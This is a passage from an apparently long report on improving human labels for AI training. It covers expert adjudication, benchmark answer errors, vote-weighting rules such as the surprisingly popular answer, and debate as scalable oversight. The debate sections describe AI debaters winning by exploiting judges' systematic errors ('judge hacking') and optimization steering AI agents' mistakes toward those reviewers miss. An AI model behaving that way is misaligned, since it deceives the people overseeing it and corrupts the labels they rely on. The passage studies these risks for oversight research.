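Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, or about 6%. It raised 97 grades and lowered 16, so the majority's errors were mostly missed damage. Of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse damage, the majority had graded 25 as mild or healthy.

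To find out why majorities err, the researchers had three ophthalmologists (eye doctors without the extra retina training) grade the same photographs. Their majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 photographs. In 36% of these, they had missed tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved marks left by dust or the camera lens, which they had usually mistaken for damage. Such marks appear in many photographs from the same camera, so they can cause the same mistake repeatedly.

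More graders might have fixed some of the errors. Individual specialists caught 74–82% of the moderate or worse cases. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have caught about 87%, close to the actual 88%. But extra votes don't seem to have helped with mild damage. The specialists' majority correctly graded only 62 of the 125 photographs showing mild damage, and adding the ophthalmologists' votes lowered this to 55. The ophthalmologists were slightly less accurate than the specialists, and the way the researchers broke ties may also have contributed.

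The discussions also showed that some specialists had been using the wrong definition of swelling near the center of the retina. They had counted fatty deposits up to twice as far from the center as the protocol allowed. The panel then reassessed every photograph that might show the condition. A majority vote would not have shown why the specialists disagreed, so nobody would have known which other labels to recheck.

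Krause and colleagues trained an AI model to grade such photographs, using more than 1.6 million with ordinary labels. They adjudicated another 3,737, or 0.22% of the total, and used these to make design choices, such as how detailed the input images should be. Better labels can make the benefit of such a choice easier to see. The model's score for detecting mild or worse damage was the chance that it would rank a random damaged retina above a random healthy one. More detailed images raised this score from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was measured against the adjudicated grades, but by only about 1% when it was measured against the majority's grades. A developer who relied on the majority's grades might have decided that detailed images weren't worth using.

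For moderate or worse damage, the finished model scored 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier one. But it also had more training data, more detailed images and a newer design than the earlier model. The researchers didn't compare it with a version tuned on majority labels, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from adjudication. The adjudicated grades may also contain errors, because the panel discussed only photographs its members had disagreed on and so wouldn't have caught damage that all three missed.

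### Experts and skilled non-experts

Even for written questions, a company may not be able to replace experts with educated labelers who have a search engine. GPQA, a benchmark released in 2023, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field answered them, as did skilled people from other fields who could search the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts got 65% right, while the non-experts got 34% after spending more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would have given 25%.

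GPQA's questions are designed to be hard to look up. The gap between experts and non-experts should be much smaller for popular myths, which a labeler can often check in a minute if they suspect the claim might be false.

After reading the writer's reasoning, the experts identified a clear mistake of their own on about a quarter of the questions where they had disagreed with the writer. If those answers are counted as agreement, the experts agreed with the writer on 74% of questions rather than 65%. In the remaining disagreements, either the writer or the expert could have been wrong, or the question could have been unclear.

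AI models have since overtaken both groups on this test. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared, against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45% on the 198 questions that best separated experts from non-experts. Vals AI no longer tests new models on them because scores are so high. For technical questions with settled answers, a current model is therefore probably a better first check than a non-expert with a search engine. These scores are weaker evidence of how well models handle popular myths, which GPQA wasn't designed to test.

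### Grading with physicians' criteria

Experts can also write the grading criteria instead of judging every answer themselves. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped write the criteria for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), the benchmark has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. GPT-4.1 checks a model's replies against these criteria. For example, a criterion might subtract points for recommending antibiotics for a cold, and even a grader who believed that antibiotics kill viruses could apply it correctly.

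Even with written criteria, physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would have split on about 35%. HealthBench's developers put agreement at 55–75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. These figures are probably lower than the 77.5% agreement in the simple count because they weight met and unmet criteria equally, although unmet ones are rarer.

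A vote would settle few of these disagreements, because 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. A project could reduce some disagreement by supplying missing details, such as a patient's age, before consulting experts. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When medicine had no clear answer, they split on only 13.4%, perhaps because they agreed that the reply should admit the uncertainty. The effect of supplying details would be limited, since these types of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

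*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two separate groups of physicians grade the same replies and found substantial but uneven agreement. Many of the hard cases were replies that seemed broadly plausible but omitted something important, such as when to seek emergency care.

### When the experts are wrong

Professionals can share misconceptions about their own work. In 2012, Dekker and co-authors surveyed 242 British and Dutch teachers who were interested in brain research. Nearly half believed that people use only ten percent of their brains. More than 90% believed that students learn better when taught in their preferred "learning style", such as visual or auditory, which experiments have not supported. Teachers with more general knowledge about the brain believed more of the myths, perhaps because they had picked up facts and myths from the same sources. Teachers specialize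 in learning, though not in neuroscience, so a company could reasonably hire them to label questions about learning. A panel of three would probably agree on learning styles and have no disagreement to discuss.

Someone also has to choose the experts. A company that tests candidates against its own researchers' judgments, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, will favor people who share those researchers' errors. A safer test would include questions about common misconceptions in the field, with answers taken from published research.

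Experts also need time. In *MedRealMM* (2026), physicians who had ample time and reference materials wrote better replies to patients than physicians had given in ordinary online consultations. The study doesn't separate the effect of time from that of the materials, or from any differences between the physicians.

In some areas, even careful experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reached the expected diagnosis for 75.3% of breast biopsies, but for only 48% of those with borderline abnormal cells. In another study they cite, pathologists who examined the same borderline biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. For cases like these, recording the experts' disagreement would be more accurate than forcing a consensus, which would hide the uncertainty.

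Humanity's Last Exam shows how many errors can remain in a test written by experts. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions with the help of human experts. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

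The exam's makers then did their own check and found an error rate of 18% in a similar set of questions, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as wrong, according to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Much of the gap between the two audits could therefore come from the rule for settling disagreements. If 18% of the answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%, and scoring higher would require reproducing some of the experts' mistakes.

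The makers filtered out questions that leading AI models answered correctly, which probably increased the error rate, because an answer counted as correct if it matched the expert's. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models answer 80% of the others correctly. The filter removes 760 good questions and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 bad ones, because a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the expert. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

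The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the makers cleaned up the original questions with input from research communities and divided the new set equally between reasoning and knowledge.

### Spending a fixed budget

Experts are too expensive to check every label, so a company has to choose which ones to send them. At $100 an hour, roughly the rate GPQA reports, 300 15-minute reviews cost $7,500. Having three experts discuss each item would at least triple that.

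An obvious choice is to send experts the items on which ordinary labelers disagree. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 100 of which involve misconceptions, with five labelers per question. It shows where the wrong labels would be if 70% of labelers believed each misconception, as before, and if 90% did.

| Vote | Wrong labels if 70% believe | Wrong labels if 90% believe |
|---|---|---|
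| 3–2 | 77 of 275 (28%) | 53 of 239 (22%) |
| 4–1 | 42 of 413 (10%) | 39 of 407 (9%) |
| 5–0 | 17 of 312 (5%) | 59 of 354 (17%) |

Suppose the company can afford 300 reviews and the experts are always right. If 70% of labelers believe the misconceptions, reviewing the closest votes first would correct about 80 of the 136 wrong labels, compared with about 41 for a random sample. But most of those 80 would be random errors on ordinary questions, and about 51 of the 100 misconceptions would still have wrong labels. The 17 unanimous errors would also remain, since none of those items would reach an expert.

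Disagreement is a worse guide to which labels are wrong when misconceptions are more widespread. If 90% of labelers believe the misconceptions, unanimous labels are wrong more often than 4–1 labels. In that case, the company should review the 3–2 votes first, the unanimous items next, and the 4–1 votes last.

The company won't know in advance which column describes its data, but it can find out by auditing a random sample of unanimous items. In a sample of 50, it should expect about three errors in the first case and eight in the second. In the first case, moving 50 reviews from the closest votes to this audit would lose about seven corrections. The audit makes up for that if each error it finds leads to two or three more corrections elsewhere. This is plausible for a popular myth, because the company can search its data for every item on the same subject, as the retina specialists did after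 discovering the wrong definition.

Predicting which items need a second opinion before paying for one would save money, but it may be difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict physicians' disagreements from features such as the length and wording of the text. Given one case that split physicians and one that didn't, their best model using such features would pick out the split case only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

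An AI model could help find unanimous errors. Items where a capable model contradicts all five labelers are more likely than average to have wrong labels, so the filter that concentrated bad answers in Humanity's Last Exam would be useful for choosing which items to audit. The company should still choose part of the audit at random, since the model may share the labelers' misconception.

Experts also make mistakes, which matters most when the existing labels are accurate. If 5% of unanimous labels are wrong and a single expert errs on 5% of true-or-false items, replacing the labels with the expert's would introduce about as many errors as it removed. A company can reduce this risk by adjudicating each item the expert disputes and changing the label only if the evidence supports the change.

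## Weighting votes by calibration, confidence and surprise

Experts are too expensive to label everything, so a company may also want to learn more from its ordinary labelers. Extra votes don't remove an error that labelers share, so the company needs other information. It could look at how each labeler voted on other questions, ask how sure they are, test them on questions with known answers, or ask how they expect others to vote. There is a rule for using each kind of information.

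### Judging labelers by how often they agree

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how accurate each labeler is when nobody knows the right answers. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority's answers, and measures how often each labeler agrees with them. It then gives more weight to those who agree more often, works out the labels again, and repeats these steps until the results settle. In a simplified version, a labeler with estimated accuracy a gets

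weight = log( a / (1 − a) )

and the answer with the larger total weight becomes the label. The full method makes separate estimates of how well each labeler recognizes true and false statements.

Suppose three people label 100 statements, ten of which are popular myths. A and B believe all ten myths, and C believes none of them. Each person also makes a few careless mistakes on the other 90 statements, but no two people mislabel the same one.

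| Labeler | Right on 90 ordinary statements | Right on 10 myths | Actual accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 0 | 85% | 95% |
| B | 85 | 0 | 85% | 95% |
| C | 88 | 10 | 98% | 88% |

Weights based on actual accuracy would give C 3.9 and A and B 1.7 each, so C would outvote them on every myth. But the company knows only how often each person agreed with the majority. That measure counts C's correct answers about the myths against C, so A and B get 2.9 each, C gets 2.0, and all ten myths keep the label "true". Repeating the steps barely changes this.

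The method is better at dealing with unreliable labelers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that, with simulated labelers, the method recovered the right label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority vote. The gain was about 9 to 11 points when the labelers missed correct matches more often than they accepted wrong ones. The method can correct a habit like that because the habit affects many items. A false belief about the brain affects only a few, and if most labelers share it, the method counts the correct votes as errors.

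### Trusting the most confident labelers

Another approach is to ask each labeler for the probability that a statement is true. The company then averages the answers,

average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

and labels the statement "true" if the result is above 50%. Suppose three labelers think the ten percent figure is 60% likely to be true, and two who have read about it say 5%. The average is 38%, so the label is "false", although a majority vote would have made it "true". But if the three believers had said 85%, the average would have been 53% and the myth would have won. The rule therefore depends on whether people who are right are also more confident.

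In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) found that this depends on the question. People working alone judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and rated their confidence. Koriat afterwards matched them into pairs and compared ways of choosing one answer from each pair, adjusting for the fact that some people are always more confident than others.

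| Whose answer counts | Accuracy on items most people got right | Accuracy on items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The more accurate person overall | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| The more confident person on that item | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| The less confident person on that item | 79.2% | 31.9% |

On items that most people got wrong, the less confident of two people was more likely to be right. These items were visual judgments, but Koriat found the same pattern in earlier data on general knowledge. When two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

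Koriat proposes that people draw on a largely shared pool of associations and feel sure when most of those that come to mind favor the same answer. Someone asked to name Australia's capital may think of Sydney's size and its opera house, which both wrongly suggest Sydney. Confidence therefore rises with an answer's popularity, and it indicates accuracy only when the popular answer is right.

A company that looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss this problem. In Koriat's experiment, trusting the more confident person raised accuracy by 3.4 points on items that most people got right and lowered it by 6.7 points on items that most people got wrong, so it would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of the items were of the second kind. If the same figures applied to a project where 10% of items involved misconceptions, overall accuracy would rise by about 2.4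 points while accuracy on the misconceptions fell by 6.7.

### Correcting each labeler's confidence

A labeler is well calibrated if 80% of the claims they rate as 80% likely are true. Many people are overconfident, but a company can measure this with test questions and correct for it. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, do this with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. The correction is

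corrected log-odds = stated log-odds / c − b

where c measures how much the person overstates their confidence and b measures any general lean towards "true". The company averages the corrected figures and labels the claim "true" if the result is above zero.

Suppose three labelers rate the ten percent myth as 90% likely to be true, and two rate it as 10% likely. The average log-odds are 0.44, so the myth is labeled "true". But suppose the three believers had been right on only 60% of the test questions where they claimed to be 90% sure, while the other two were well calibrated. Correcting for this shrinks the believers' log-odds from 2.2 to 0.4 and lowers the average to −0.64, so the label changes to "false".

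Weighting votes by calibration works only if the test questions distinguish people who believe the myth from people who don't. On ordinary questions, believers may be as well calibrated as anyone else, and would then keep their full weight. A better test would include other common misconceptions, though someone who can spot myths about medicine may still believe one about the brain.

Stinson and colleagues compared several rules using 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Each of 376 American participants rated every claim and had 20 seconds for each. The table shows roughly how accurate each rule was when every claim had many ratings.

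| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person's rating, chosen at random | 62% |
| Majority vote | 70% |
| Average rating | 75% |
| Average log-odds | 77% |
| Average log-odds, corrected for each person | 82% |
| Model of each person's ratings, using no known answers | 83% |

Log-odds probably did better than plain averages because they give more weight to people who are nearly certain. To correct each person's ratings, the researchers used the right answers to 600 of the claims and measured accuracy on the other 600. Applying one correction to the whole group didn't help, so the gain came from correcting for differences between people. Few companies would want to ask every labeler 600 test questions.

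The model in the last row needed no test questions. It extends Dawid and Skene's approach from yes-or-no votes to probability ratings, and Stinson and colleagues found that it worked better than the yes-or-no version. Although C lost influence in the earlier example, people who know more may be identifiable in a large and varied crowd from their ratings of ordinary claims. Their extra weight could then decide the result on some claims that mislead most people.

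The majority was wrong on about 30% of claims and the best rules on 17%, a reduction of over two fifths. The best rules still got about 200 labels in 1,200 wrong. More ratings would probably not have fixed many of these errors, since the best rules' accuracy had levelled off by about 50 ratings per claim. Unlike in ordinary labeling, six of the seven groups of participants learned the right answers as they went along, but the rules' accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

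Tracking individuals is difficult when each person rates only a few items, so the researchers trained a simple model on five numbers that describe how the ratings of a claim are spread out, including their average and how lopsided they are. The model might learn, for example, that a few very confident dissenters are a warning sign. After training on 100 or more claims with known answers, it reached about 83% with 188 ratings per claim. It did about as well with 75 ratings, but with 25 or fewer it was no longer significantly better than simpler rules.

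### The surprisingly popular answer

Most people who learn that the ten percent figure is a myth also learn that many others believe it. A rule introduced by Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, makes use of this kind of knowledge. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The rule is to choose answer A if

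actual share of votes for A > average predicted share for A

Suppose 70% of labelers say the ten percent figure is true and predict that 90% of people will agree. The other 30% say it is false but predict that 80% will call it true. On average, labelers predict that 87% will say "true". Only 70% do, so "false" is the surprisingly popular answer, with 30% of the votes instead of the predicted 13%.

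The researchers' example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. "Yes" gets fewer votes than people predict, so the rule correctly chooses "no". When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" gets more votes than people predict, and the rule correctly keeps the majority's answer.

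### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Prelec and colleagues proved that votes and confidence ratings can't always identify the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly from the evidence they have. They constructed idealized versions of the two capital questions that produce identical votes and confidence ratings but have opposite correct answers.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
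| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only the first three rows must give both questions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The questions differ in what people knew before considering their own evidence, and the predictions reflect this difference. In the Philadelphia case, common knowledge slightly favors "yes", so many people would vote yes even if the correct answer were "no". In the Columbia case, common knowledge favors "no", so a large yes vote is stronger evidence for "yes".

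A second theorem shows that, for ideal respondents, the surprisingly popular rule always picks the right answer to a yes-or-no question, provided that the crowd is very large and not unanimous. Suppose 60% of people would vote yes if the right answer were "no", and 90% would if it were "yes". People know these figures but not which answer is right, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the average prediction, if the right answer is "no", and 90%, above the average prediction, if it is "yes". In both cases, the right answer gets more votes than people predict on average.

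Real people may not know how popular their beliefs are. Suppose 60% of labelers think that antibiotics kill viruses and predict that 55% will agree, while the other 40% know better and predict that only 20% believe it. The average prediction is 41%, so the false answer is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. The rule also can't help when everyone believes the myth, because there is no informed minority to find.

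The rule can also favor fringe beliefs. If 4% of labelers said that the moon landings were fake, and labelers predicted on average that 3% would say so, the rule would choose the conspiracy theory. People with unusual false beliefs often know that they are outnumbered, just as experts do.

### How well it worked

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, and it made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also asked about confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than majority vote and 24% fewer than confidence-weighted voting.

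The gain was largest on state capitals, where errors fell by 48%. Those questions suit the rule unusually well. Each asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, and people who know that it isn't can guess that others will think it is. On 80 general-knowledge questions, errors fell by only 14%, even though the researchers had chosen the questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, predicted a fairly even split on 81% of these questions, which left the rule little information to use. This result may be the most relevant to AI training, since companies have often used similar workers.

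In another experiment, art professionals, mostly gallery managers, estimated the prices of 20th-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, but a vote counts that assumption once for every voter, so people can make a shared error without believing anything false. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

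Later tests on forecasts showed smaller gains and some losses. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on people's predictions of American sports results and the 2018 US elections.

| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
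| 216 football games | Students with high scores on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 election races | All online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 election races | Workers with high scores on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 110 election races | Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The differences are small and could be due to chance, but the rule did best among people whose knowledge the researchers had tested. An earlier football study also lost its main encouraging result after a coding error was fixed. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*, by Lee, Danileiko and Vi, reports that the rule had picked 170 of 256 winners, not 174, and so did slightly worse than a majority vote of the same participants. In one game, 22% of participants backed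 the Cleveland Browns when people expected 20% to, so the rule chose the Browns, who lost. Forecasts are a hard test because no informed minority can know the result in advance, so they provide less evidence about misconceptions than tests on facts do.

A later analysis was more favorable to the surprisingly popular rule on factual questions. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) used answers that another team had collected. On 50 state-capital questions, majority vote made 24 errors and the rule made 7. On 500 school science statements, majority vote made 114 errors and the rule made 81. On the easiest 100 science statements, however, majority vote made 3 errors and the rule made 4, so the rule offers little where most people already know the answer.

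### Other ways to use predictions

Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler rule that sides with whichever group better predicts the crowd's average estimate. In their example, two people think a statement is false and predict an average estimate of 55%, while four think it is true and predict 75%. The actual average is 60%, so the rule chooses "false". The rule made 2 errors on the state capitals and 79 on the science statements. It relies on people who know the facts also being better at predicting others' estimates. This was usually true in their data, but the connection was weaker for harder science statements.

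Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, instead weight each person's estimate by

weight = | own estimate − predicted average estimate of others |

divided by the total for everyone. A labeler who gives the ten percent figure a 5% chance of being true, but expects others to say 80%, gets a raw weight of 0.75. One who says 90% and expects others to say 85% gets only 0.05. With one such skeptic and four such believers, the weighted average is 23%, so the skeptic wins. On the 500 science statements, a version of this method that also pushed the final estimates towards 0 or 100% scored about six points higher than simple averaging on a 100-point accuracy scale. But a lone conspiracy theorist would get as much weight as a lone expert.

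### How many labelers it takes

The surprisingly popular rule also needs more labelers than most companies use. Take the earlier example of 900 ordinary questions, which each labeler gets right 80% of the time, and 100 misconceptions, which 70% of labelers believe. Suppose that for each misconception, labelers make the predictions described above for the ten percent myth, and that for each ordinary question, they all predict that 70% of people will choose the right answer.

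| Labelers per item | Wrong by majority: ordinary | Wrong by majority: misconceptions | Wrong by surprise: ordinary | Wrong by surprise: misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 84 | 236 | 17 |
| 25 | fewer than 1 | 98 | 98 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 8 | 0 |

With five labelers, the surprisingly popular rule fixes most of the misconceptions but gets so many ordinary labels wrong that total errors nearly double. If three of the five choose the right answer, they are a majority, but their 60% share is below the predicted 70%, so the rule rejects their answer. With 25 labelers, the rule makes about as many errors as majority voting, and only with larger panels does it make clearly fewer. The exact figures depend on the invented predictions, but small panels will always give noisy vote shares.

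A company with small panels could use the rule to choose items for expert review instead of letting it change labels. In this example, with 25 labelers, the rule would disagree with the majority on about 195 items, and the majority would be wrong on about half of them. Reviewing these items would be a much better use of an expert's time than reviewing a random sample, in which about 10% of the labels would be wrong.

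### Preference data and the cost of another question

The experiments above used quizzes, images and forecasts rather than preference data, and it is unclear whether any developer has trained a reward model on labels combined by these rules. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority vote as the standard way to combine several people's preferences. It also found that reward models tend to score answers as decisively when labelers disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. Minority votes may therefore have little effect unless the developer acts on them before training.

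*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a similar rule, which would give less weight in reward-model training to labelers whose choices change when they see the same comparison again, in different wording or in a different order. This should reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, but someone who firmly believes the ten percent myth would probably choose it every time and keep full weight.

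The surprisingly popular rule is also poorly suited to preference questions. A labeler may predict that others will prefer the longer or friendlier reply, but that prediction isn't evidence about whether the reply's claims are true. It would be safer to ask separately whether the central claim is true and how many people will say it is. Rankings are even harder because the original method would require a prediction for every possible order of the options. For the nine answers that OpenAI's labelers sometimes ranked, that would be 362,880 orders. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes this problem and develops a method that needs only partial votes and predictions.

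An extra question costs little by itself. Prelec's online participants took an average of 17 seconds to give a vote, a confidence rating and a prediction, so the prediction may have taken about six seconds. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports paying 5 cents for a label that should take 20 seconds. At that rate, six more seconds would add 1.5 cents, or 30%, to the cost of each label.

A project that now pays one person 5 cents per comparison would pay about $1.63 for a panel of 25 people who each give a label and a prediction. That is too much to spend on every item, but far less than the $25 that a 15-minute expert review costs at $100 an hour. A company could therefore reserve these panels for factual claims it suspects are popular myths, and send experts the claims where the surprisingly popular answer differs from the majority's.

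## Debate before a judge who holds the misconception

Voting rules can use only what labelers already know, so they fail when almost nobody on a panel has heard that the ten percent figure is a myth. Debate can supply the missing facts. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or AI judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for problems where people find it hard to judge an AI system's answer (Kovařík and Carey, 2019, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*).

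The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A judge who reads a confident answer saying that people use only a tenth of their brains may see nothing wrong with it. In a debate, the opponent can point out that damage to almost any part of the brain causes harm, which would be odd if most of it were unused. The judge doesn't have to think of this objection and only needs to notice that the other side has no good reply. If the truth usually wins, developers can use the verdicts as labels, and training the debaters to win also trains them to argue for the truth.

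### When the judge's error is systematic

A vote among several judges won't help if they all believe the myth, and the debater defending the popular answer then starts ahead.

Training can widen this lead, because it rewards any argument that wins. Suppose a debater could support a false claim with 100 arguments, and each has an independent 1% chance of relying on something the judge wrongly believes. The chance that at least one does is 63%, and training on many verdicts can teach the debater to find it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do research, optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as several arguments that all trace back to one magazine article.

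*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) also treats systematic human error as a weak point. In theoretical models of debate, a person judges small parts of an argument as part of a larger procedure. Asking the person enough times can remove random noise from the answers, but the procedure's safety also depends on getting good results despite the person's systematic errors. Hilton and Irving discuss ways to strengthen the procedure, but expect these to solve only part of the problem.

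In 2026 Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in theory that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, which they called "judge hacking". They suggested diverse juries as a possible remedy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). But they also predicted that a jury whose members share a bias would keep the majority's error. They consider it crucial to test juries on the claims where a hostile debater could do the most damage, since good average results could hide failures on those claims.

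### Debates about COVID-19

Several earlier experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science fiction story, and a judge who couldn't see it had to answer a question about it. Unlike someone who believes a myth, that judge didn't start with an answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who already had strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 skeptics. The judges assessed claims such as "homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks." They answered once, questioned the AI over three rounds, and then answered again. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers using relevant sources. In consultancy,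 the usual comparison for debate, one copy argued for a single assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Right before → after debate | Right before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy. This advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 for skeptics, which could be chance (p = 0.2). Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The advantages differed mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate. Each of the 68 judges assessed several claims, so their answers were not fully independent. In a statistical model that allowed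 for this, the difference between the two groups' advantages was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Mainstream judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of sessions under both procedures. But they switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. Debate therefore did better than consultancy with these judges because fewer of them abandoned a right answer. Of all the judges in the study, those who started out wrong and were at least 70% confident are the closest to people with a firmly held misconception. Debate corrected 33% of them and consultancy 42%, a difference that could be chance.

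A consultant who argued for the right answer corrected 75% of the judges who had been wrong, but a consultant who argued for the wrong answer talked half of the judges out of a right answer. A company that already knows the truth would probably do better to explain it to labelers than to stage a debate. Debate is more useful when the company doesn't know which side is right.

Before the debates, the skeptics judged 62% of the claims correctly, almost as many as the mainstream judges did. The results therefore don't show how well debate works on claims that most judges get wrong.

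### Debates about little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics. They first asked about a general belief, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound. They recruited people, and randomly removed some responses where necessary, so that roughly half held the false belief. They then asked a related, more specific question, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. Some people read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer. Everyone then answered the specific question again, without looking anything up.

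| Procedure | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, people with the false general belief | 45 people | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the debate group, 19 people switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. This improvement was significant even after adjusting for the number of tests (p = 0.028). People with the false general belief gained the most, but their gain was not significant after the same adjustment (p = 0.163), and they were still wrong more often than right. Consultancy left accuracy about the same but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

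The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. With groups of this size, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group improved by about 19 points more than the consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 17, but it had started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

The voting results also call for caution because the researchers formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate but had not voted together. Most of the improvement came from the debates, since individual judges in the pooled debate and deliberation data were already right 61.3% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority. In groups where most members held the false general belief, the weighted vote was right 44.4% of the time after debate. By Condorcet's theorem, larger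 juries would do even worse unless debate first made each judge more likely to be right than wrong.

The topics differ from entrenched misconceptions because Carro and colleagues chose subjects that people would know little about. Average confidence before the debates was only 58 out of 100. Someone who has believed the ten percent figure since school is probably harder to persuade. Less confident judges did gain slightly more from debate, but this difference could be due to chance. However, a well-known myth usually has well-known rebuttals that a debater can use. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts check them. One statement labeled true was that 3D printing had enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ.

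### AI judges

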